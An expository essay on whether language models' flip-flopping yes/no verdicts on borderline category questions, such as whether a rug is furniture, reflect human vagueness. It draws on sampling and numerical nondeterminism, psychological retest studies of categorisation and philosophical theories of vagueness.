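# Whether language models' unstable verdicts on borderline cases reflect human vagueness

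## Borderline cases, and how a language model arrives at a yes or a no

A rug is a borderline case of furniture. A person asked today and again next month whether it counts may give different answers, and so may a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, if asked twice. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) found that students often reversed themselves between sessions on items such as bookends, but not on chairs or cucumbers.

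A model's reversals, like people's, might occur because the word "furniture" has no agreed boundary, which the model has absorbed from human writing. Or they might come from a random draw or from the layout of the prompt (the text that the user sends), in which case their resemblance to people's reversals would be a coincidence.

The cause of unstable verdicts matters because people instruct models in vague words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives examples: platforms have models label "hate speech", employers may have them rank who is "qualified", and in 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for "sex acts". If verdicts flip because the word has no precise boundary, somebody has to define it further or decide the case, but if the prompt's format is the cause, the prompt needs fixing and a new definition won't help.

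### Vagueness and what resembles it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, though philosophers disagree about whether such a word still has a hidden boundary. A borderline case is an item that competent speakers who know the relevant facts neither clearly include in a category nor clearly exclude from it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the examples of a 180 cm man who might be called tall, a receptacle somewhere between a vase and a bowl, and an elevator that might be called a vehicle. More measuring would not settle any of these cases, because the meaning of the word fixes no agreed boundary.

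Borderline cases have no sharp boundary either. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. So a researcher who sorts items into "clear" and "borderline" has to choose a cut-off that isn't set by the meanings of the words.

An ambiguous word, by contrast, has several meanings. "Bat" names an animal and a piece of sports equipment, and a speaker can clear up the doubt by saying which one she meant. She can't remove vagueness this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a speaker can declare that by "child" she meant an immature offspring and not just anybody's offspring, but she can't make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" merely by intending it. "Rug" is also ambiguous, since it is slang for a hairpiece, and if a judge answers no because she has hairpieces in mind, her answer does not reflect the vagueness of "furniture".

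Writers do not always distinguish vagueness from ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the competing readings are close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity" to cover both. A finding about how models handle "ambiguity" may therefore concern either.

Ignorance of the facts can look just like vagueness. Suppose nobody can tell by looking whether a certain boy is obese. His mother can divide his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres, and on that test a value above 30 counts as obese. The calculation leaves some cases doubtful, but much of the original doubt was about the boy, not the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a borderline case relative if inquiry could settle it and absolute if no inquiry could. Only the absolute kind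 fits the definition of a borderline case, which assumes that the speakers already know the facts. Similarly, an étagère (a set of open display shelves) is clearly furniture, but someone who doesn't know the word will guess whether it is, and may guess differently next time.

An incomplete instruction is a different case, because the person asking knows the missing detail. Suppose a removal firm asks for a list of the furniture in a flat but does not say that it means everything that goes in the van. That detail would settle whether the rug belongs on the list. Supplying such details reduces the doubt but does not eliminate vagueness. "Tall" needs a comparison group, but even once the group is fixed, some people will be borderline tall for that group.

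### From scores to a verdict

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, not by consulting a list of furniture. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token.

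If the prompt demands a single word, one such step decides the verdict. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" have any appreciable chance. Softmax then reduces to

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where *g* is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". The size of *g* is the item's margin, its distance from the point at which yes and no are equally likely. *T* is the temperature, a number that the user or the operator of the service sets. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one concentrates them on the leading candidate.

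The decoder usually picks the token by sampling. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose stretch contains that number. Only this draw is random, not the scores, so an operator who fixes the random number generator's starting point and everything else will get the same token back. Otherwise, two runs will disagree with probability 2*p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the probability of yes. The table applies both formulas to two invented margins, 0.4 for a rug and 3 for a lamp.

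| Temperature | Rug: chance of yes | Rug: two runs differ | Lamp: chance of yes | Lamp: two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 95% | 9% |
| 2 | 55% | 50% | 82% | 30% |

The lamp's flip rate grows about sixtyfold from the top row to the bottom one, though the scores and the word "furniture" stay the same. A model's flip rate therefore means little without its temperature, and a match with the human rate of reversals doesn't show much, since somebody could adjust the temperature until the two rates agreed. But temperature cannot change which of the two items flips more often, because that depends on the margins. Where the flips occur is therefore better evidence than how often they occur overall.

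The 60 per cent is the chance that the word "yes" comes next, not the degree to which a rug is furniture. Anything that makes "yes" a likelier opening for a reply will raise it.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the top-scoring token every time. The same prompt should then always get the same answer, but often it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on current traffic and affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Other people's requests can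 therefore change the last digits of the scores for a user's own prompt.

Thinking Machines sent one model 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses shared the same first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the code so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

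This has far fewer chances to happen in a one-word verdict than in a long text. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran texts through a small model first alone and then in batches of 32. The top candidate changed at 62 of the 32,640 steps they checked. At each of those 62 steps, the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, which in a two-way choice means a split of about 51 to 49. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. The number format also matters. In a separate comparison, a coarser 16-bit format that is common in deployed systems made the typical disturbance eight times as large and raised the number of changed top candidates from 45 to 320, while a 32-bit format produced none.

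Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities over 50 runs of each configuration on four kinds of chip. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The noise in the underlying scores was about the same size throughout, but softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, reduces its effect near 0 and 1. Changing the gap between two candidates' scores by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.001. Unlike temperature, this noise can also reverse the order of two candidates.

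At temperature zero, rounding can flip a one-word verdict only when yes and no have nearly equal probabilities. We can expect this in borderline cases, but it may also happen because the training text contained little about the item or because the prompt is unclear, and the flip looks the same in each case.

Most models that the public uses have also gone through instruction tuning, a further round of training on requests paired with the kind of reply the developer wants. Without it, a model continues text, and may follow "Is a rug furniture?" with another question instead of an answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite calibration studies, which compare a model's probabilities with how often it is right, as evidence that instruction tuning also biases models towards overconfidence. If it has the same effect on category questions, a model that would have split 60 to 40 on the rug might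 split 95 to 5 after tuning, and the chance that two runs disagree would fall from 48 per cent to under 10. A steady answer from a tuned model is therefore weak evidence that the rug is a clear case for it.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its verdict, sometimes thousands of tokens of them, and two runs can diverge at any token. One run might start from what furniture is for and another from where shops display it, and each might then reach its verdict with little uncertainty. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9 per cent with the type and number of chips and the batch size, even though the decoder always chose the most probable token. When a model answers at once, a researcher with access to the probabilities can read the split between yes and no from a single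 step. After a chain of reasoning, the final step may show near certainty for whichever answer the reasoning favoured, so the researcher has to measure the split over many complete runs.

### Three kinds of instability

"Inconsistent" can describe several different findings about a model. One is a resampling flip, where the same model changes its verdict when given the identical prompt again. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs (2025)* measures this by repeating multiple-choice questions, where a change is easy to spot because each answer is a single letter. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models (2026)* reports that gpt-4o-mini's open-ended outputs differed about a quarter of the time on exact repeats at temperature zero, and llama3.1-8b's less than a tenth of the time, but two outputs can differ in phrasing and still agree on the verdict.

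A wording flip is a change of verdict when someone rephrases or reformats a question without changing its meaning. The drift study separated altered prompts from exact repeats and found markedly more variation with the altered prompts. The evaluation method can also affect how closely a model matches human judgments. *VAQUUM (2025)* found this when it tested models that handle both images and text on vague quantity words such as "many" and "few".

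Between-model disagreement means that different models give different verdicts on the same item. *The One-Word Census (2026)* asked 105 models to name a member of a category and counted each model's most frequent answer once. Across 14 categories, the top answer accounted for 75 per cent of the models' answers, against 34 per cent of people's, though the study does not present this comparison as a matched experiment. Figures like these measure agreement across models and do not show whether any one model would repeat its own answer.

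Studies often report one of these quantities under the name of another, and the error can be large. A researcher might ask a question in two phrasings, once each, at temperature 1. If the model answers yes 60 per cent of the time under both phrasings, the two answers will differ 48 per cent of the time, and the researcher may report sensitivity to wording where there is none. If the model instead answers yes 99 per cent of the time under one phrasing and 1 per cent under the other, exact repeats will differ in only 2 per cent of pairs, so the model will seem stable even though changing the phrasing reverses the verdict almost every time. Researchers can distinguish these two situations only by running each phrasing repeatedly.

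The human counterpart of disagreement between models is disagreement between people. When a model's verdict flips on resampling, the nearest counterpart is a person changing their answer between two sessions. The comparison is loose, because the person has lived through some weeks in between, whereas an unchanged model starts both runs from the same stored numbers.

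## How people change their own category judgments between sessions

In the best-known measurement of people's reversals, McCloskey and Glucksberg had 30 Princeton undergraduates judge 540 item-category pairs, such as apple and fruit, and then judge them again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, from 1 to 10.

On average, 17 per cent of the answers were non-modal, meaning that they differed from the answer most people gave to that item. Students changed 12 per cent of their answers in the second session (the retest inconsistency), or about 65 answers per student.

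The reversals clustered on items of intermediate typicality, such as the bookends. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports reversal rates of up to 22 per cent for borderline questions, such as whether an olive is a fruit or a sponge is a kitchen utensil. Even on these questions, people mostly repeated their earlier answers, whereas answering by coin toss would produce reversals about half the time.

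The overall 12 per cent therefore depends on how many clear cases, such as the cucumber, the researchers included. Fewer clear cases would have given a higher figure, and every average in this literature depends on the mix of cases in the same way.

Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, repeated the experiment with students at the University of Chicago, using eight categories of 24 items each and a gap of three to four weeks. They told participants to judge afresh and not to try to recall their earlier answers. A student who remembers saying yes may say it again for consistency, which would make her judgment look steadier than it is. Among the 20 students who got the question without any context, 19 per cent of answers were non-modal and 10 per cent changed on retest. For items in the middle of the typicality scale,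 across all groups, the figures were higher, at about 35 and 18 per cent.

### Typicality and the chance of a yes

One explanation for why typicality affects yes-or-no answers is that people compare the item with a prototype, a mental summary of what members of the category are like, and say yes if the resemblance exceeds some threshold. If the threshold varies slightly from person to person and from day to day, people will always judge a chair to be furniture and never a cucumber, but their answers about bookends will vary.

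This explanation predicts that the chance of a yes rises with typicality along an S-shaped curve. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, tested the prediction on 482 of the items from the 1978 experiment. The curve that he fitted was

z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

where typicality includes a correction for differences between the category lists, and *z* is a position on the standard bell curve. The area under the bell curve to the left of *z* is the predicted chance of a yes. An item with a typicality of 3 gets a 12 per cent chance, an item at 5 gets 48 per cent, and an item at 8 gets 95 per cent. Near the middle, one extra point of typicality raises the chance by about 22 percentage points, but going from 8 to 9 adds only 4.

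The curve accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in how often people said yes. Some of that fit came from clear cases, since any sensible theory predicts that nobody will call a bee a bird. Hampton therefore repeated the test on the 324 items for which between 5 and 95 per cent of answers were yes. The predicted and observed chances of a yes still correlated at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

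In the fish category, the probability of a yes ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 among items with typicality ratings between 5 and 6. Across all the categories, people accepted 36 items much more or much less often than typicality predicted. They accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often than predicted, and whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often. They also accepted refrigerators, stoves and sewing machines as furniture, orange juice as a fruit, and fever as a disease less often than predicted.

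To find out why, Hampton asked 20 more students whether they knew each item, whether it belonged only "technically speaking", and whether it was really a part or product of a member, as orange juice is a product of a fruit. Their answers explained some of the gaps. People had rated unfamiliar items as untypical without necessarily excluding them, and in the biological categories they gave more weight to technical considerations when deciding membership than when rating typicality. Among artefacts, an item was less likely to be accepted as a member if it fitted another category better, which may explain the result for the refrigerator, since "appliance" suits it well.

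Some students marked tadpoles, sharks and seahorses as fish only technically speaking, while others marked the same animals as technically *not* fish. Hampton suggests that these animals may have been borderline cases, or that students may have believed there was an expert rule without knowing enough to apply it. If the second explanation is right, a reversal about the seahorse would reflect ignorance of zoology and would be weak evidence that "fish" is vague.

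Hampton's curve pools people's answers, which he acknowledges is a limitation. A 70 per cent chance of a yes could mean that everyone wavers, or that seven people in ten always say yes and the other three never do. He defends the pooling by noting that the items that divided the group in 1978 were also, to a high degree, the ones on which individuals changed their answers.

Koriat and Sorka (2017) studied individuals more directly by having them make the same decision several times. People were faster and more confident when they gave the answer they gave more often. Koriat and Sorka propose that a person draws on a sample of considerations each time, and that her confidence reflects how likely she is to reach the same decision on another occasion. If that is right, someone who calls a rug furniture on three occasions out of four should feel less sure on the occasion when she says it isn't.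 This would be hard to reconcile with the idea that reversals are mostly careless mistakes, since there is no obvious reason why a careless mistake should make her less confident.

### What happens when people know the purpose

People may change their category judgments between sessions because the question leaves out the context. The psychologists Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks argued that this omission is largely why categories look vague in experiments. Someone asked whether a television is furniture might answer differently depending on whether she was designing the look of a living room or working out how many electrical outlets it needed. If the experimenter gives no context, she picks one, and may pick another next month. Each concept she uses could be perfectly well defined. Her doubt about the television would then be about what the question means, and a fuller instruction would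 remove it.

Hampton and colleagues designed their replication to test this idea. Twenty students got the bare question, and two other groups of 20 read a scenario before judging each category. In the practical scenarios, the aim was to put things where people would expect to find them, such as in a department store's stock database (for furniture and tools) or a library index (for sports and sciences). The technical scenarios involved official consequences, such as tax rules for furniture or government funding for sports. If missing context causes reversals, both scenario groups should have reversed less often than the group with no scenario. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed on retest.

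| Category | No scenario | Practical scenario | Technical scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Fruit | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Fish | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Insects | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Sports | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Sciences | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Tools | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Furniture | 11 | 7 | 15 |
| All categories | 10 | 9 | 11 |

The scenarios made no reliable difference overall. They also did not bring people into closer agreement with each other. Non-modal answers made up 18.6 per cent without a scenario, 17.1 per cent with a practical one and 18.0 per cent with a technical one. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a five-point change in retest consistency, but it had only a 70 per cent chance of detecting a three-point change. A small benefit therefore remains possible, but missing context cannot be the main cause of the reversals if nearly all of them remain when context is supplied.

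The department store was the exception. Both categories tested with that scenario had their lowest reversal rates there, and people also disagreed less with each other about tools. Students seem to have pictured the shop floor. They became less willing to count electrical appliances as furniture, presumably because a store sells them in another department. The task only called for a stock database, but the scenario reminded people of how stores already sort their goods, and they used that sorting.

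Participants may have skimmed the other stories and answered as they would have anyway, so in a second experiment 40 new students had to explain each scenario aloud and spend a minute considering how they would approach the task. They understood the stories well enough, but most said they would go by the item's characteristics and their own "gut feeling". The extra thought did not reduce non-modal answers. In the technical condition they rose to 21 per cent, from 18 per cent in the first experiment, and in the practical condition they stayed at 17 per cent. These students judged each item only once, so the experiment can't show whether explaining the scenarios aloud would have made them more consistent over time.

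A third experiment dropped the forced choice. Another 40 students could mark an item as "not at all" or "completely" a member of a category, or choose one of seven grades in between. For items in the middle of the typicality scale, they chose an intermediate grade only 25 to 30 per cent of the time. Apparently they were content to give a definite answer about a doubtful item most of the time, which suggests that the lack of an intermediate option isn't the only reason people reverse their yes-or-no judgments.

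The researchers caution that this result may not hold for every purpose, because their scenarios varied the purpose of a classification without favouring any particular set of items. They expect that people classifying sports for a foundation that promotes public fitness would include disco dancing and leave out chess. So a purpose that singles out a quality can probably change people's answers, but telling them only that the classification is for a tax rule or a library index has very little effect.

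### A changed threshold or a changed criterion

People can differ in the criteria they use for a category as well as in where they set the threshold. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, illustrate this with three people who disagree about whether chess and hiking are sports. The first thinks that a sport should be competitive and game-like. The other two require physical effort, which rules out chess, but they can still disagree about whether hiking takes enough of it.

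The dispute over hiking is a case of degree vagueness, where it is unsettled how much of a fixed quality an item needs to belong to the category. The dispute between the first person and the other two is a case of criterial vagueness, where it is unsettled which qualities decide membership. Psychologists had generally assumed that different people may use different criteria, but that when one person changes her judgment, only her threshold has moved. Verheyen and colleagues examined whether a single person's criterion can change too.

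Sixty first-year psychology students at KU Leuven in Belgium judged whether 132 items belonged to given categories, and repeated the test about a month later. Of the items, 72 came from the ordinary categories of fish, sports and tools. The other 60 came from ad hoc categories, which people put together for a particular goal: what to save if the house is on fire, means of transport from Brussels to London, and hunting weapons. Students could answer yes, no or "unknown", which was for items they had never heard of or could read in more than one sense.

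Students changed their answers on 16 per cent of the questions about ordinary categories and 19 per cent of those about ad hoc ones. The researchers had expected ad hoc categories to be less stable, because people have no settled idea of them in memory, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only eight of the 132 items got the same answer both times from every student, and all eight are clear members of their categories: goldfish, trout, skiing, swimming, tennis, axe, hammer and, among things to rescue from a burning house, people. At least one student changed their answer about each of the clear non-members, so a little of the inconsistency probably comes from lapses of attention.

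A raw count of reversals can't separate the two kinds of vagueness, since a changed answer about hiking looks the same whichever caused it. The pattern across many items can. Verheyen and colleagues looked for that pattern with a mixture model, a statistical model that assumes that the answers come from several hidden groups and works out who probably belongs to which. The chance that a person says yes to an item follows an S-shaped curve, of which the standard version is

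P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β − θ)))

The item value β is how strongly the item displays the quality that counts, and the personal threshold θ is how much of that quality the person demands. The item's margin is β − θ, and when it is zero, the chance of a yes is one half. The steepness α determines how quickly that chance moves towards 0 or 1 as the margin moves away from zero. A high α has the same effect as a low temperature in a language model. Each person also belongs to a latent group, which the researchers infer from the answers because they can't observe it. Each group has its own steepness and item values, since groups can judge by different qualities. Hiking, for example, scores high on effort but low on competition.

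This invented example uses a steepness of 2 for both groups. In the effort group, hiking has a value of 1 and chess −2. In the competition group, chess has a value of 1 and hiking −1. The table shows one student's first session and two possible second sessions.

| Session | Criterion | Threshold | Hiking: chance of yes | Chess: chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Effort | 0.5 | 73% | under 1% |
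| Second, stricter | Effort | 1.5 | 27% | under 1% |
| Second, new criterion | Competition | 0.5 | 5% | 73% |

The student is likely to drop hiking in both versions of the second session. A stricter threshold lowers every item's chance of being included, while a new criterion lowers the chance for hiking and raises it for chess. With 20 or more items per category, the model can use these opposite changes to determine which group's list of values better fits a person's answers.

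The formula also allows the student to reverse her answer when nothing about her has changed. If she keeps the effort criterion and the threshold of 0.5, her answers about hiking will still differ in 39 per cent of pairs of sessions, because the model treats every answer as a chance event. Verheyen and colleagues use the term degree vagueness for inconsistency under the same criterion, but their group assignments cannot show how much of this inconsistency comes from changes in the threshold and how much from chance around an unchanged threshold.

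To estimate the item values reliably, the researchers combined the new answers with those of about 250 people per category from earlier studies, which had found two groups in each of the six categories. They entered each student's two sessions as if they came from two different people, so nothing in the model favoured putting both sessions in the same group.

### How many people switched criteria

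The model put 73 per cent of the students in different groups on the two occasions for at least one category. This is direct evidence against the assumption that one person sticks to one criterion, but the figure makes switching look more common than it was, because each student had six chances to switch. The switches that the paper reports for each category add up to 67 out of 360 student-category combinations, or 19 per cent. If everyone had a 19 per cent chance of switching in each category, about 71 per cent would switch at least once, which is close to the observed 73 per cent. In a typical category, four students in five kept their criterion and still reversed some of their answers.

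Tools had the most switches (17 students) and transport the fewest (7). The ordinary categories had somewhat more switches than the ad hoc ones, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

Verheyen and colleagues warn that their percentages probably overstate how common criterial vagueness is, because they picked categories in which earlier studies had already found two groups of people using different criteria. Not all categories show this division. By the same method, it appeared in five of the eight categories in the Chicago experiment and in six of ten ad hoc categories in another study. The choice of categories and the decision to count a move from "unknown" to yes or no as a reversal may also help explain why their 16 per cent exceeds the 12 and 10 per cent of the earlier experiments. Their items were mostly borderline cases, which would push the rate up further.

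Some of the 67 switches could be sorting errors. The model has only 20 to 24 answers from each student in each category, so if a few change by chance, the student may be put in the other group even though her criterion hasn't changed. This is less worrying because students who switched tended to have a high probability of belonging to a group in one session and a low probability in the other, so their assignments were mostly not close.

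The finding is compatible with the Chicago experiment, because people can keep switching criteria even when they are told the purpose. A scenario about the funding of sport doesn't say whether effort or skill makes something a sport, so a person can take it seriously and still switch between the two. The activities in the Chicago data divide the same way, since aerobics and jogging take effort but little skill, whereas darts, billiards and croquet take skill but little effort. With or without the scenario, students gave skill more weight in deciding membership than typicality ratings would suggest, yet the scenario left them about as inconsistent over sports as before.

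It is harder to say where criterial vagueness ends and ambiguity begins. Verheyen and colleagues suggest that people have several "functional meanings" of a word available, such as a zoological and a seafood meaning of "fish", and retrieve one or another by chance. If these really are separate meanings, like those of "bat", reversals between them would not be a sign of vagueness. The Chicago experiment gives this reading little support, since students who classified fish for an ecological agency reversed themselves no less often than students with no scenario. But only 3 per cent of answers changed without a scenario, so there was little inconsistency for one to reduce. Ambiguity seems a less natural description of the ad hoc categories. Someone who wants to travel from Brussels to London quickly one month and comfortably the next has changed her priorities, but not the meaning of "means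 of transport".

Verheyen and colleagues also explain why they prefer to study reversals and not just disagreement between people. Someone with a form of red-green colour blindness may consistently, and without doubt, call a light by a different colour name from everyone else. Tall people set a higher bar for calling somebody tall. Such differences can persist without anyone wavering, but they don't explain why a person reverses her own judgment within a month, since her eyesight and height stay much the same.

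What a person has just seen can also affect a borderline judgment. In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) showed people coloured squares that ran gradually from green to blue or from yellow to orange. People tended to switch categories early, so they were more likely to call a middle square blue if the series had begun with green than if it had begun with blue. The researchers had been looking for the opposite effect, hysteresis, in which people keep the first category for longer. The early switching appeared both when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about one. Some of the reversals in the retest experiments could have a similar origin, since a rug might seem less like furniture straight after a table than straight after a bucket. Verheyen and colleagues randomised the order of the items for each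 participant, which prevents order from favouring one answer across the whole group, but order could still affect an individual's verdict. It is hard to guess from the colour results how much order contributes, because a list of household objects has no smooth progression from one category to the next.

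## What it would take for a model to share human vagueness

People mostly reverse their verdicts on items of middling typicality, and they do so for several reasons, including a shifted threshold, a changed criterion and the occasional lapse of attention. The claim that a language model's reversals mirror human ones could mean that the model is unstable on the same items as people, that its answers split in the same proportions as theirs, or that its reversals have the same causes.

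Each of these can be true while the next is false. Suppose 65 per cent of people call a rug furniture and 40 per cent call bookends furniture, while everyone agrees about chairs and cucumbers. A model that answers yes 20 per cent of the time for the rug and 85 per cent of the time for the bookends, and whose answers for chairs and cucumbers never change, is unstable on the same items as people but gets the proportions badly wrong. A short program could match the proportions by looking up each item's percentage in a published survey and drawing a random number. But it would have nothing in common with a person hesitating over a rug, and it could not answer for an item missing from the survey.

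Language models could be repeating memorised answers, since McCloskey and Glucksberg printed figures for individual items in an appendix, and the training text may include such tables. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested this possibility for judgments about whether somebody had broken a rule, using new scenarios written after the cut-off date of the models' training data. The rule's wording and its purpose still affected the models' verdicts, as they affect people's. People also relied less on the wording in the new scenarios than in the old ones, and the models shifted the same way. This is good evidence that the models weren't repeating memorised answers, at least about rules, though the researchers concede that their way of prompting may have caused some of the resemblance.

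A model's unstable verdicts could have the same cause as people's, even though a random draw picks the model's answer. The draw matters little unless the scores for yes and no are close, so the relevant cause is whatever brings them close. That could be conflicting human usage of the word, or something else, such as sparse training text.

Asking a model for its reasons may not reliably show whether it shares human vagueness, because even people's reasons are a poor guide to their verdicts. In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, Hampton and Passanisi (2015) had students in Sicily rate how typical items were of a category and how important features were to it, then repeat both tasks a week later. On both tasks, students agreed with their own earlier ratings more than with each other's. Yet across five samples, pairs of people who rated the items alike did not tend to rate the features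 alike.

### Whether a flip is a mistake

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who calls a rug furniture today and denies it next month has made a mistake. According to epistemicism, she has, because the word "furniture" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, describes borderline cases in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* as cases of unavoidable ignorance. The word "bald" could easily have had a very slightly more demanding meaning, and speakers can't tell that meaning from the actual one. Someone who truly says that Jack is bald could therefore have said something false in the same words, even if Jack had exactly the same hair. Williamson thinks that a person knows something only if she couldn't easily have been wrong in this way, so even the true verdict is not knowledge.

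So if neither the rug nor the meaning of "furniture" has changed, one verdict is false and the other is right by luck. The same would be true of a model's conflicting verdicts. A model has processed far more uses of the word than any speaker has encountered, but that may not help it locate the boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson thinks the boundary depends on the usage of many speakers in a way that is as unpredictable as long-term weather.

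It would be hard to refute epistemicism by watching how people answer. Wright (2019), in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, imagines 100 soldiers lined up by height, from 6 ft 6 in down to 5 ft 6 in. A judge must say by eye whether each is at least 5 ft 10 in. If the heights are evenly spaced, neighbours differ by about an eighth of an inch. The judge will be confident at both ends of the line but will hesitate and contradict herself somewhere in between. Yet the boundary is sharp, and a tape measure would find it. A cluster of flipped verdicts in the middle of a range is therefore not enough to show that a word is vague, whether the judge is a person or a model.

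The more common complaint is that the hidden boundary is hard to believe. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, objects that nobody can explain how "tall" became attached to one exact height. If Scots and New Zealanders use the word differently, either one community is systematically wrong or each has its own boundary. The same question then arises for smaller and smaller groups, until every speaker has a private boundary. Epistemicists reply that nobody needs to have set the boundary. They think words acquire much of their meaning passively, by default.

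Supervaluationism explains vagueness without a hidden boundary. A vague word can be made precise in many admissible ways, and a statement using it is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. "This rug is furniture" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. But "Either this rug is furniture or it isn't" is true on all of them, so it is true.

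This is a theory of truth, not behaviour, so it needs a further assumption to explain flips. Perhaps a person who has to answer yes or no adopts one sharpening each time, and flips when they adopt a different one. Hampton similarly proposes that people may treat other speakers or contexts as different ways of completing a partly defined concept.

Anyone who adopts a sharpening has to apply it consistently. If she calls a man of 180 cm tall, she must also call a man of 183 cm tall. Suppose a judge says yes to the shorter man 60 per cent of the time and to the taller man 70 per cent. If she uses one sharpening for both answers, she will never accept the shorter man and reject the taller. If each answer is an independent draw, she will do so 18 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.3). A model asked about the two men in separate conversations makes independent draws, so it will produce these absurd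 combinations even if its flip rate on each man matches a human's. To find out whether it can keep to one standard, a researcher has to ask about both men in the same conversation.

A person's answers about different items are related to some extent. Hampton and Passanisi cite a 2014 study by Zee, Storms and Verheyen in which people tended to count both roller skates and skateboards as vehicles, or neither.

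### Verdicts that may differ without fault

Other philosophers think that neither of two opposite verdicts on a borderline case need be a mistake. Diana Raffman argues in *Unruly Words* (2014) that competent speakers can apply a vague word in several ways, even in a fixed context. In a review of the book, Åkerman describes Raffman's example of 30 coloured patches that run from blue to green in small steps. A speaker has to stop saying "blue" somewhere, but several stopping places are permissible, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

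In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1994) calls permissible disagreement the essence of vagueness. If you regard Jones as bald and I don't, we may both be competent. Philosophers often call this faultless disagreement. If such disagreement were never permissible, every case would require one particular verdict, and the boundary would be sharp. Wright also uses such disagreement to argue against the view that borderline statements are neither true nor false, since on that view we would both be mistaken about Jones.

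The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that learning a variation is permissible should not make people less confident. A professor who spells the word "judgment" is not shaken to learn that "judgement" is also correct. But someone who has called Martha a woman, and then learns that Martha is younger than she looks and a borderline case, will retreat to saying that Martha might be one. This is a reason not to treat a borderline verdict as a choice of spelling. It is less of a problem for Wright, who in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases* allows a person to hold an opinion about a borderline case while denying that she is in a position to claim knowledge. The speaker who retreats to "might" could be withdrawing only her claim to knowledge.

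This reading is the most favorable to a model's flips, since changing the verdict on whether a rug is furniture need not be an error. But it permits such changes only for competent users of the word. Wright discusses what competence requires while arguing against Stephen Schiffer's proposal that borderline cases call for a special kind of partial belief. He imagines a man called Hugh who gives every opinion with complete conviction and, when he reverses himself about a borderline case, says that his earlier answer was completely wrong. Wright still thinks that Hugh understands the words, because his verdicts otherwise follow a normal pattern. By the same standard, a model that answers with a flat "yes" and later a flat "no" hasn't thereby shown that it fails to understand "furniture".

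Wright requires a borderline verdict to be sincere, and it is unclear what would make a sampled word sincere. A person who tossed a coin and reported the result as her opinion would not be exercising the freedom he describes. Defenders of the comparison would have to argue that the model's scores function as an inclination to judge, and that sampling only expresses that inclination.

Requiring a verdict can also produce flips. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes someone who can see that a glass is between 60 and 70 per cent full and is asked by someone who can't see it whether it is "pretty full". The person may say yes, say no or do something else, such as keep quiet. A researcher who makes a model answer only yes or no removes the other options. If the model then wavers between the two, it may be partly because of that restriction.

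### One speaker or many

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question about a rug 100 times, and it answers yes 66 times. She could treat the answers as coming from one speaker asked 100 times, or from 100 speakers asked once each.

A model might behave like many speakers rather than one because it learns by predicting text from many writers. Where those writers disagree, the best prediction gives each continuation a probability equal to its share of the text, and sampling from that prediction is like picking a writer at random. Researchers have already used language models to simulate groups of human participants, and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites two such studies from 2023.

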